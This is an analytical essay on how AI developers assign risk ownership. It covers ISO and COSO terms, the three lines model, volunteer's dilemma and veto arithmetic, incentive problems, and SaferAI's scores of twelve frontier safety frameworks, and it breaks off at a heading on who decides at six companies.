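# Who owns a risk inside an AI developer, and whether it matters

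## What it means to own a risk, and how companies divide the work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Somebody then has to judge whether the danger is small enough to accept, and somebody should answer for it if that judgement was wrong. Risk ownership means settling in advance who these people are and what powers they have. Banks and government departments do this routinely, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI developers have adopted parts of the practice. No study has yet compared developers to see whether risk ownership makes their models safer, so the case for it rests on theory, experience in other industries and events at a handful of companies.

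Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and early tests suggest it could help people with little technical skill break into computer systems. OpenAI was in a similar position in August 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded after a few days of internal tests on Astra, then an unreleased model, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the more severe of the two danger levels in its safety rules. In all but the smallest companies, different people create such a risk, measure it, accept it, check the work and have the power to stop the release. All of them could be called "responsible", so specialists use narrower terms.

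### Owners, decisions and warnings

*Risk Management* (2022), a voluntary vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the usual definition of a risk owner: the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Someone who has only one of the two does not own the risk in ISO's sense. For example, a safety researcher who will be blamed if a new model helps an attacker break into a hospital's network, but who cannot delay the launch, has accountability without authority. A product head who sets the launch date has authority, but very little accountability if their pay and position depend only on sales.

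ISO's general guideline, *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, is slightly stricter. In it, ISO tells top management and oversight bodies to "identify individuals" with that accountability and authority, whereas its vocabulary also allows an "entity", such as a committee. Part of the disagreement about AI developers depends on this small difference.

The owner of a risk is accountable for how it is managed, though others may do the work of reducing it. ISO can therefore say in one guideline that everyone in an organisation has responsibility for managing risk and that top management is accountable for it. The Australian Department of Finance's *RMG 211*, guidance for government bodies, separates the roles more sharply. A control owner implements a safeguard, maintains it and reports on how well it works. A treatment owner carries out further measures where the safeguards leave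 too much risk. The risk owner is accountable for managing the risk as a whole, and has to challenge the people who run the controls and treatments. In the hacking case, the engineers who operate a filter against malicious requests are control owners. If the filter lets too much through and another team starts checking customers' identities, that team is a treatment owner. The risk owner, rather than either team, is accountable for whether the model ends up helping criminals.

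Accountability also includes the possibility of consequences, in addition to the duty to explain oneself, which is called answerability. If a chief executive must brief the board, but the board could never in practice discipline or remove them, the chief executive is answerable to the board but not accountable to it.

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular decision, such as approving a release or stopping a training run. ISO advises organisations to identify where, when and how they make different types of decisions, "and by whom", which amounts to listing their decision rights. The person who approves the release need not be the person who owns the risk, though a company that separates these roles should know that it has done so. A veto is a decision right that lets one person block an action whatever the others think. A veto over a release lets its holder stop the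 release but not order it.

ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", which can come before any safeguard exists. For AI releases, it is more useful to limit the term to a decision to go ahead with the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Under the ISO guideline, the organisation chooses safeguards, installs them, assesses whether they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation repeats the process. The remaining risk, or residual risk, can include risk that nobody has identified, so whoever accepts the hacking risk also accepts the risk from methods of attack that no tester thought of. An accepted risk stays under monitoring and review, so the acceptance can lapse when the facts change.

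An escalation path is the route by which a warning passes from the person who notices a problem to someone who can act on it. The Australian Department of Finance's *Element 2*, a companion guidance document, lists lines of reporting and escalation among the things a risk framework should set out. If a tester finds on a Friday night that the filter fails whenever the user writes in Welsh, the path specifies whom to call, and whom to call next if nobody answers.

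### Enterprise risk management and the three lines

Enterprise risk management means managing all of a company's risks through one process, which senior management and the board oversee. A widely used framework for it comes from COSO, a committee sponsored by five American professional associations in accounting, finance and auditing. In COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), management has overall responsibility for risk, while the board reviews and challenges the strategy and the amount of risk that management proposes to take. One argument for a single process is that a risk can start in one part of a company and cause damage in another. For example, if an AI developer's research team trains a model that is skilled at hacking, the sales staff, lawyers and security team have to deal with the results.

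ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. If a hospital loses its records to an attacker, that is not, on the face of it, the developer's loss. The developer's risk process will cover that harm only if the company has made avoiding it an objective, or if it leads to lawsuits or bad press for the company. Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that risk teams at big technology companies mostly deal with business risks, such as litigation and reputation, and that harm to society is usually not a major concern for them. A developer could therefore have complete enterprise risk management and still have no owner for the harm that outsiders care about.

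The three lines model divides the work within such a process. Its origins are unclear, but Schuett dates the first explicit mentions to about 2003 and says it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when supervisors began recommending it to banks. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists in risk, security, law or compliance who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. They may tell a product team that its safety test was too easy, but the team remains responsible for managing the risk. The third line is internal audit, whose employees work independently of management, examine whether everyone else's arrangements are adequate, and report to both the board and management.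 The board delegates authority to management, decides how much risk the company should take, and hires and fires the head of audit.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version, which was formerly called the "three lines of defense". Zack's *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement* reports that the first line in the 2013 text consisted of "functions that own and manage risks". The IIA (2020) dropped "of defense" from the name because, it said, decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves.

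The revision also loosened the structure. The lines are now roles rather than boxes on an organisation chart, and the IIA allows a company to blend first-line and second-line roles, even in one person. The first line is still responsible for managing risk, including at banks whose regulators insist on a risk officer who reports directly to the board. Internal audit still takes no management decisions, and if the head of audit also runs risk management, the board must find someone else to audit that part. The looser version suits a small laboratory better, but it makes a company's claim to follow the model less informative, since the company can now make that claim in good faith even if the same manager builds the product and challenges its safety.

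### The lines inside an AI company

Schuett drew up an organisation chart to show how big technology companies and specialist AI laboratories could adopt the model, which, judging by public information, neither group had done at the time. Research and product teams form the first line. The lowest level of responsibility lies with the research lead in charge of a project at a laboratory, and with the manager of an individual AI product at a big technology company. Above them are middle managers and then an executive, typically the chief technology officer for products or the chief scientific officer for research. Schuett advises against splitting the top level between two executives, because that can dilute responsibility.

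This advice is hard to follow in the hacking case. The research side gave the model its ability and the product side decides who may use it, so both executives are natural owners of the risk. The first person above both on Schuett's chart is the chief executive. Either the chief executive owns the risk, along with everything else, or the company has to pick one of the two executives and give that person some power over the other's work.

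The second line contains the legal and compliance team and a risk management team. The risk management team is led by a chief risk officer, who is the single point of accountability for the risk management process. In the hacking case, the risk team would ask whether the testers gave the model the tools that a real attacker would have, and whether anyone had seriously tried to get past the filter. A team's line depends on its power to decide. A legal department belongs to the second line if it only writes opinions, but to the first if it is responsible for ensuring compliance. Schuett is wary of placing technical safety, ethics and policy teams in the second line, though they seem to fit there, because in practice they rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk.

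The internal audit team reports to the board's audit committee. Auditors can interview research leads, attend development meetings, look for flaws in the company's deployment rules, or bring in a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They don't have to retest the model themselves. In 2023, most big technology companies had an internal audit department, though these often neglected AI's risks to society. The AI laboratories usually had no such department.

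Schuett expects this arrangement to help in three ways. It should expose gaps in coverage, which arise when nobody is responsible for a risk, when two teams each assume the other is handling it, or when the person responsible lacks the time or expertise. It should also identify practices that seem sound in theory but fail in use, which Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the arrangement. Finally, it should give the board information that doesn't come from the executives it oversees. Outside directors need this because they work part-time and know mostly what those executives tell them.

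Little of this is established, as Schuett acknowledges, so the three benefits are best read as reasonable predictions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, contains several moderate and severe cases, but no public data show whether gaps in coverage caused any of them. Schuett found no high-quality study, in any industry, of whether the three lines reduce risk. The closest research covered internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but managers' impressions are a weak measure of safety. Critics of the model's record in banking have also argued that putting several people in charge leaves no one really in charge.

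### Where ownership should sit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal mainly from the research organisation SaferAI, would make designated senior managers the owners of specific risks. These managers would sit on a committee for risk decisions, follow go/no-go rules, and have an escalation process quick enough for a technology whose risks change fast. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the process but is "importantly not a risk owner", because advising on decisions and also making them would be a conflict of interest. A central risk team would support the officer. Campos and colleagues call this team enterprise risk management, as many companies do, although COSO had expressly said that enterprise risk management is not "a function or department".

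Campos and colleagues agree with Schuett on the chief risk officer, but they mention only senior managers, while Schuett's chain of responsibility begins with the research lead. A senior manager can hold back a launch and find money for safeguards, and a research lead usually can do neither. But the research lead knows what the tests found. Campos and colleagues warn that staff at every level have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior management may receive only a small fraction of what it needs to know. Moving ownership upwards therefore gives the risk owner more authority but less information, and a company that does it has to take more care over its escalation path.

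A more obvious worry is that senior managers want to ship. Suppose that the chief technology officer owns the hacking risk, hears from the chief risk officer that the filter is too weak, and releases the model anyway. The chief risk officer has done everything that the job allows. In the scheme of Campos and colleagues, the remaining checks are the board, which may learn of the release late, and a set of limits that the company wrote down beforehand. Much depends on those limits. In a fictional example, the developer decides that once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its security must meet level 3 of a published scale to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. That scale concerns theft of the model. For unskilled attackers who simply open an account, Campos and colleagues suggest a more suitable control, based on the number of times users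 get past the model's safeguards each month. In either case, the developer must pause development if it cannot meet the required level. The owner therefore cannot accept risk beyond the limit, provided that the owner cannot also rewrite it.

The alternative is to move the decision away from the people who build and sell. Anthropic has partly done this with a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy as giving this officer and the chief executive together the "ultimate determination" on whether a model is likely to have reached a danger threshold, and notes that the policy does not specify whether the officer owns all AI-related risks. An officer with this much power to decide has joined the first line, by the test Schuett applies to lawyers. The reasoning of Campos and colleagues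 implies that the company then needs somebody else to challenge the officer.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of leaders from across the company, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group also assesses the residual risk and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The group has no veto, and leadership decides whether to accept the risk. These rules may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI regarded its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

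There is a fair case for making a central body the owner, whether a team, an officer or a committee. One model may sit behind a chatbot, a coding tool and thousands of other companies' products, and no single product head sees all the ways an attacker could use it. Specialists in cyberattack are scarce, so it makes sense to put them in one place. A central body also has no launch date of its own to meet. But it often lacks the authority that ISO's definition requires. If it cannot change the training plan, spend money on safeguards or hold up the release, it can measure the risk but not manage it. If it can only advise, the risk still belongs to whoever can reject its advice. A company that wants its safety team to own the hacking risk has to give that team power over other people's schedules, which is most of the difficulty.

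### When a post is empty

Campos and colleagues recommend a risk register, a running list that gives each risk an owner, a level before and after safeguards, the indicators staff should watch, and a plan of action with deadlines. A developer that followed their advice and Schuett's chart might assign the roles for the hacking risk as follows.

| Task | Who has it | If nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
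| Creating the risk | The research lead who trains the model; the product head who opens it to customers | This post always has a holder. Without one executive over both, each can regard the risk as the other's. |
| Measuring it | A team of testers, whose methods the risk team challenges | The company cannot tell whether the model has crossed a limit. |
| Running the safeguards | The engineers who operate the filter | The filter works on launch day and decays as attackers learn. |
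| Accepting what remains | The chief technology officer, as risk owner | The model goes out on the planned date without a decision. |
| Checking the work | Internal audit | An easy test and a hard one produce the same reassuring report. |
| Stopping the release | The chief executive, and anyone with a veto | Warnings reach people who agree with them and cannot act. |

When nobody is responsible for accepting a risk, the gap is harder to notice from inside the company than a gap at any other stage. The testers have written their report, the engineers have built the filter, the lawyers have raised no objection, and each group can truthfully say that it did its part. Unless one person has to sign a statement that the remaining risk is tolerable, the release can go ahead on schedule without anyone deciding to accept that risk, and afterwards there is nobody to ask why it seemed acceptable.

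A less obvious problem is a power to stop that covers too little. A veto over release does not prevent thieves from stealing a dangerous model, or staff from misusing it, while it is still in the laboratory. OpenAI recognised this in its 2025 rules, which require safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Somebody must then have the right to halt a training run, and that may well not be the person who approves products. They must also be able to use that right at short notice. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra overnight, after tests that took only a few days, and a risk committee that meets once a month would have heard about it weeks later.

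## Why naming an owner could help, do nothing or do harm

A right to halt a training run protects people only if its holder is willing to use it. Political theory and game theory give reasons to think that one person named in advance is more likely to act than a group of capable colleagues. Economics and sociology give reasons to think that naming someone makes no difference or makes matters worse. Most of this work is about governments, factories, animals and guards at nuclear plants, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy, but some of it is precise enough to show when naming an owner should help.

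### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. The problem matters for prevention as well as fairness, because the threat of consequences is unlikely to change people's behaviour unless they believe beforehand that they are responsible.

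Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that we can hold individuals responsible more often than people assume if we stop accepting bad excuses. Suppose the engineer who signed off the filter in the hacking case says that somebody else would have signed it anyway. Every colleague who could have signed can say the same, so if we accept the excuse, nobody was responsible for the signature. Or suppose the chief technology officer says they didn't know the testers had failed to try Welsh. Thompson thinks an executive can be responsible for a lapse they didn't foresee if lapses of that kind were likely, as they are when everyone has strong reasons to finish fast.

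Even so, Thompson thinks that the harm from a financial crisis or an oil spill exceeds what the people involved, taken together, can fairly answer for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such claims of a shortfall are "too quick" and come mainly from a faulty method. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance and making them accountable for watching how the organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes. If they neglect that duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the damage. Thompson admits that appointing overseers also adds to the number of people involved, which is what made blame hard to assign in the first place.

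An overseer of this kind is accountable for the testing and approval process, while a risk owner in ISO's sense is accountable for the hacking risk itself. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, and points out that the two conflict. People learn an organisation's weaknesses largely by working there, often through friendships with the colleagues whose work an overseer must judge. Risk owners face the same difficulty.

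This is a good argument about blame, but it has a gap as an argument about prevention, because a capable group might fix the problem without a named owner.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game that shows why it might not. Suppose that n employees have each noticed that the filter is failing, and that one report to the chief executive would get it fixed. Whoever reports it loses c, in time and in colleagues' goodwill. If anyone reports it, each of the n employees gains b, perhaps because none of them wants to work for a company whose model broke into a hospital. Since b is larger than c, an employee who was the only one to notice would report it. But each of them has to decide without talking to the others.

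An employee who reports gets b − c for certain. An employee who stays silent gets b, unless all the others stay silent too. If each person stays silent with probability q, the other n − 1 are all silent with probability q^(n−1), and silence is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. The group settles where the two choices are worth the same, since otherwise everyone would prefer one of them. Setting b − c equal to b × (1 − q^(n−1)) gives q^(n−1) = c/b. The chance that all n people stay silent is q^n, which works out as:

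(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 4% for two people, 9% for three and about 17% for ten. It keeps rising as the group grows but never passes 20%. In the group of ten, each person stays silent about 84% of the time. Archetti (2009) derived the same result in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* for animals deciding whether to risk an alarm call when they spot a predator.

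Archetti notes that a group can avoid this problem by settling in advance who will act. Florida scrub jays do this by taking turns as sentinels, with little overlap between shifts. A company does it with a named owner or an on-call rota. The owner then has no one else to wait for and acts whenever b is larger than c.

Naming an owner can do harm because once everybody knows that the owner will deal with a warning, nobody else has a reason to. The chance that nobody acts then becomes the chance that the owner fails. If the owner is on leave, or misunderstands one warning in four, the company would have done better with ten unassigned employees, for whom the chance that nobody acts is 17%. A named deputy is therefore worth having, as long as the deputy takes over at a definite moment, such as after an hour without a reply.

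The result also depends on what the owner personally stands to gain or lose. If c is larger than b, the owner never acts. Suppose that delaying the launch would cost the product head a $200,000 bonus, that there is a 5% chance of disaster without the delay, and that a disaster would cost the product head $1 million in pay and prospects. The delay costs the product head $200,000 and saves them $50,000 on average, so a purely self-interested product head launches, whether the disaster would cost hospitals $5 million or $5 billion. People are not usually so selfish, but *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) reports an experiment in which between 17% and 42% of participants declined to help someone at a small cost even when nobody else could.

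ISO's insistence on both authority and accountability makes sense in these terms. Authority lowers c, because an owner who clearly has the right to delay a launch doesn't have to fight for it. Accountability raises b, because the owner has more to lose from a disaster. A company that names an owner without changing b or c solves only the problem of waiting.

It could also lower c for everyone. With ten unassigned employees, cutting c from a fifth of the benefit to a fiftieth reduces the chance of silence from 17% to about 1.3%. Protection from retaliation might therefore achieve much of what people expect from naming an owner. All these figures assume that employees never confer and all care equally, neither of which is true of a real laboratory, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

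### More than one veto

A developer can require several people to approve a release in case one owner fails, which gives each of them a veto. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations in which every reviewer must approve a project with organisations in which one approval is enough. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees of any size. Reviewers can pass bad projects or reject good ones, and an approval rule that reduces one kind of mistake increases the other.

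Suppose three reviewers each pass an unsafe release 30% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Approval rule | Unsafe releases that pass | Safe releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 90% |
| Any one of three may approve | 66% | 99.9% |
| Two of three must approve | 22% | 97% |
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 73% |

Three vetoes cut the unsafe releases by a factor of eleven and block more than a quarter of the safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. By Sah and Stiglitz's reasoning, a second review is worth having if the company ought to reject a project on which two reviewers disagree. If 95% of the releases that come up for review are safe, then, apart from the cost of the reviews, a second veto is worth adding when an unsafe release does more than about eight times as much damage as a safe one does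 good. The threshold rises to about 24 times for a third veto and about 73 for a fourth. A threshold of 24 is easy to meet for a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals, but not for a chatbot that is sometimes rude. A company that counts only its own losses will want fewer vetoes than the hospitals would.

Everything so far assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three base their verdicts only on the testers' report, they will tend to be right and wrong together. In the extreme case, three approvals are no better than one, and 30% of unsafe releases pass. For a milder case, suppose the report misses the danger in one unsafe model out of five, and every reviewer passes that model. Each reviewer independently passes one in eight of the rest. Each still passes 30% of unsafe models overall, but about 20% now get past all three, compared with 2.7% when their mistakes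 were independent. Even a hundred reviewers of the same report could not get that figure below 20%, so adding one tester would help more than adding 97 reviewers.

Extra reviewers may also change how the existing ones behave. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) made this argument in warning against the rush to hire more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. It gives three ways in which redundancy, the duplication of critical parts or people, can backfire. An added component can bring down the whole system, as when a fire in one engine destroys an aircraft whose other engines still work. People who know that others are on duty may shirk. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

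How much this matters depends on how strong the effects are. In Sagan's example of shirking, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead assumes that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current level, and the force becomes almost perfectly effective as it grows. No public data existed to decide between the two assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that infiltration by disloyal guards could make extra hiring counterproductive. Shirking wasted resources and made infiltration more damaging, while overconfidence alone did not make the system backfire.

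The release reviewers would have to shirk severely to cancel the benefit of having three vetoes. Three reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer only if each passes more than about 67% of unsafe releases, over twice the careful reviewer's rate. *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, a Lund University thesis, reports that researchers who study unusually reliable organisations have generally favoured redundancy because individual components will inevitably fail and overlap catches some of the failures.

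A subtler problem with shared vetoes is that using one is unpleasant. If three reviewers all privately think a release is unsafe, they face a volunteer's dilemma, because one objection is enough and each would rather a colleague made it. With the figures used earlier, there is a 9% chance that none of them objects, whereas a lone reviewer would always object. Requiring each reviewer to submit a written verdict before seeing the others' reduces the temptation to leave the objection to a colleague, since silence no longer counts as consent.

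### Why a name may not be enough

A product head at an AI developer has to release the model and keep it from doing harm. Launch dates and revenue are easy to measure, but safety is harder because a year without a disaster may be due to good safeguards or to luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyses what happens when one employee divides limited attention between tasks like these. The more the employer pays for the measurable task, the more attention the employee takes away from the other. The paper's main example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and clear writing. A flat salary can be better, even when one of the tasks can be measured well.

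If a developer makes the product head the owner of a risk but still pays them a bonus for launching on time, the owner has a reason to neglect the risk. This may be worse than naming nobody, because colleagues who would otherwise have worried about the risk now assume the owner is handling it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer some support for clear ownership, because in their model each task should have exactly one responsible person. An employee whose pay depends on an imperfect measure bears some financial risk and wants compensation for it, so a firm that splits a task between two employees has to compensate both. The model also favours giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. That fits poorly with the three lines model, which leaves risks with the people who build and sell the product.

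Holmstrom and Milgrom caution, however, that firms cannot always separate tasks in this way. Deciding how strict the filter should be is part of designing the product. A separate safety owner would need either power over the designers or the ability to persuade them while their bonuses are still at stake. It is probably easier to stop tying the product head's pay to the launch date. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, that change would itself give the product head an incentive to look after safety.

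Naming an owner could also do harm if the company names the wrong person. Thompson observes that attempts to hold individuals responsible go wrong in two ways: organisations punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, or let leaders "take responsibility" and suffer nothing. An AI developer could do both at once. If the named owner of the hacking risk is the engineer who runs the filter, that engineer will take the blame for a release date an executive chose, and the executive will be safer from blame than before. Naming the engineer therefore moves the consequences away from the person whose behaviour they might have changed.

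More personal exposure is not always better, even for an owner with real power. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls advanced AI, warn that people who face too much of it choose whichever decision is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A risk owner in that position might block a useful security model, or commission a third report that adds no new information. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge owners on whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, whatever the outcome. This is fairer to owners, but it also rewards them for good paperwork.

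Naming an owner might also have no effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations adopt formal structures to look legitimate, and then keep those structures separate from their daily work. A company can appoint a risk owner because investors and regulators expect one, and then decide whether to launch without involving the owner. From outside, that company looks the same as one where the owner decides. Its documents would be in order, so this objection is the hardest to answer with documents.

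Research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous and complicated systems with few accidents, gives a reason to doubt that the decision should be fixed to one person. In a crisis, decisions in these organisations tend to move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Rosenbacke and colleagues list other common features, including attention to near misses, protection for dissenters and the ability to interrupt routine work. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it. An AI developer that insisted on waiting for its senior risk owner could lose hours while a problem that a junior engineer had already noticed got worse.

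A company can let junior staff interrupt work and still give each risk an owner if it separates the authority to pause work from the authority to accept a risk. Anyone who sees the filter failing could pause the system for an hour, but only the owner could decide to switch it back on and accept the remaining risk. Dozens of people could then pause the system, and by the arithmetic above they would cause many false alarms. That is tolerable if pauses are short and disrupt little work, but much less so if each false alarm throws away a week of training.

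### A name, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for telling real ownership from the decorative kind. They want every AI developer to say publicly who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes. An acceptable answer has four parts:

- a named person with defined authority, and not merely a committee, function or title;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
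- a number that an outsider can measure, such as how many decisions the company changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

Requiring the owner to be a person would be stricter than ISO's vocabulary, because a committee could not be listed as the only decision-maker. The committee could still advise and challenge.

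Of the four parts, the stop best answers Meyer and Rowan's objection. A company can print a name and a date without changing anything else, but it cannot easily fake a drill in which an outside observer picks the time, the owner orders a halt, and the observer measures how long the training run takes to stop. A drill still does not show that the owner would give the order with a launch and a bonus at stake. The number of decisions changed after a challenge is better evidence of that. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider it more informative than the number of stops, since frequent stops can mean either vigilance or poor work earlier on. They expect companies to game such numbers as soon as the numbers have consequences.

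They also concede that a record of who decided provides only answerability unless it can lead to a correction, a change in the institution or a sanction. In the volunteer's dilemma, a record without consequences leaves b roughly unchanged, except for any effect of embarrassment.

The paper offers no evidence that the proposal works, and its four writers say it offers none for the theories behind it either. They support the proposal with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to product recalls, which they chose themselves and call "principles, not proof". Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. The proposal is most useful for making companies' claims checkable, which is worthwhile whether or not ownership reduces harm.

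### What the arguments predict

Each argument implies something that a researcher could observe, and some of the predictions conflict.

| Argument | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Warnings go unanswered more often when more people could answer them, and a named owner removes the difference. | Large unassigned groups respond as reliably as single owners. |
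| Private costs | Naming an owner changes little while stopping a launch costs the owner money or standing. | Owners with launch bonuses stop as many releases as owners without them. |
| Independent vetoes | An extra reviewer catches many more faults after running separate tests, and few more after reading the same report. | Another reader helps as much as another tester. |
| Shirking | Each reviewer finds fewer faults when told that others will check. | Reviewers do equally well in both cases. |
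| Detached structures | Companies with owners only on paper change no more decisions than companies without owners. | A published name alone goes with more changed decisions. |
| Excessive blame | Heavier personal penalties produce more refusals and paperwork without fewer accidents. | Accidents fall and refusals do not rise. |

A single developer could test several of these possibilities. Bunn suggested using mock attacks on nuclear sites to measure how guards perform in forces of different sizes. An AI company could likewise plant a flaw in a safety report, give the report to reviewers, and vary whether they believe anyone else will read it. It could also send a realistic warning to a shared inbox one month and to a named owner the next, and time the replies.

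Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. A developer may appoint a risk owner because its models are unusually dangerous or because it has just had an accident, which would make companies with owners look less safe than companies without. A conscientious owner may also record incidents that previously went unrecorded, so the count rises even as safety improves. The most informative comparison would be between companies required by a rule to name owners and similar companies exempt from it, with an outside body counting accidents at both.

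## What AI developers' published safety frameworks assign, and to whom

Comparing developers that name risk owners with those that do not requires first identifying which developers name them. Most of the public evidence is in frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out how developers assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies pledged to publish these frameworks. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published by then. Six more companies, including Mistral, had made the pledge but not published a framework.

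### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI divided Campos and colleagues' proposal into 65 criteria. For each company and criterion, a researcher looked for commitments on a checklist and gave a score. A company got 0% if it never mentioned the subject, 25% for partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% for a thorough approach with minor gaps. Scores of 10%, 90% and 100% were also possible. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than hedged ones ("we may consider"). Two other researchers checked all 780 scores for consistency.

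The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Within each area, the criteria carry different weights. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, and its average of 34% was the highest overall score. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

Ownership falls under governance, where the median was 20%. The scores on individual arrangements varied widely.

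| Arrangement | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Anthropic and NVIDIA, 50%; the other nine, 25% or less |
| A management committee for risk | G42, 90% | Meta, 25%; the other ten, 10% or less |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Microsoft, G42 and Cohere, 25%; the other eight, 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42, 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI, 10%; the other seven, 0% |
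| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | Four more, at least 50%; xAI and Cohere, 10% |
| A board committee for risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic, 25%; the other nine, 10% or less |

Most companies have written down how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but few have specified who owns the risk. Google DeepMind scored at least 50% for its go/no-go protocol, although it doesn't name the body that makes the decision. Such a company could describe how it tests a model's hacking ability, what result it considers dangerous and what review follows, without saying who accepts the risk.

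Microsoft came closest to what Campos and colleagues want, because it delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives. But its governance score was only 25%, partly because it wrote little about board oversight or incident response. NVIDIA was stronger on incidents, since it committed to regular safety drills, but vaguer about who owns risks. Anthropic's marks for risk ownership and for having a risk officer are both based on one post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. SaferAI could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first or second line of defense.

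SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each point. This hypothetical company would score 75% on governance, with Microsoft's risk owners, G42's risk committee, Anthropic's risk officer and OpenAI's board committee. That is 55 percentage points above the median, the widest gap in the four areas. On risk analysis the gap was only 22 points, because even the best provisions were weak. One explanation SaferAI offers for the difference is that AI developers need only adopt the ways of organising risk committees and audits that banks, airlines and nuclear operators worked out long ago, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

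Companies outside the leading five hold the highest score on 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria. SaferAI also suggests that it may be easier for a company to publish strict rules when its models are unlikely to trigger them. The scores of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, call for particular care because SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. G42 scored 90% on management risk committees, and without it the highest score would be 25%.

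### Paper and practice

SaferAI assessed only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a careful developer can score badly because its document is thin, and a detailed document can earn a high score even if staff ignore it. SaferAI cites xAI as a company that did less than it wrote, because it promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary report on a model's tests. Without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell whether a company does more or less than it has written.

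The scores also measure whether a process exists rather than how good it is. A developer can earn full marks for setting a danger threshold too high to catch anything, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. By the same logic, it could earn credit for naming a risk owner whom nobody consults.

The rankings depend on the assessors' judgement and on what they count. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI's criteria also come from one theory of good governance, so a company without a chief risk officer loses marks even if another arrangement works for it. SaferAI treats the link between a better framework and lower risk as an assumption, so the scores are good evidence of what companies have promised but weak evidence of how safe they are.

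### Who decides at six companies

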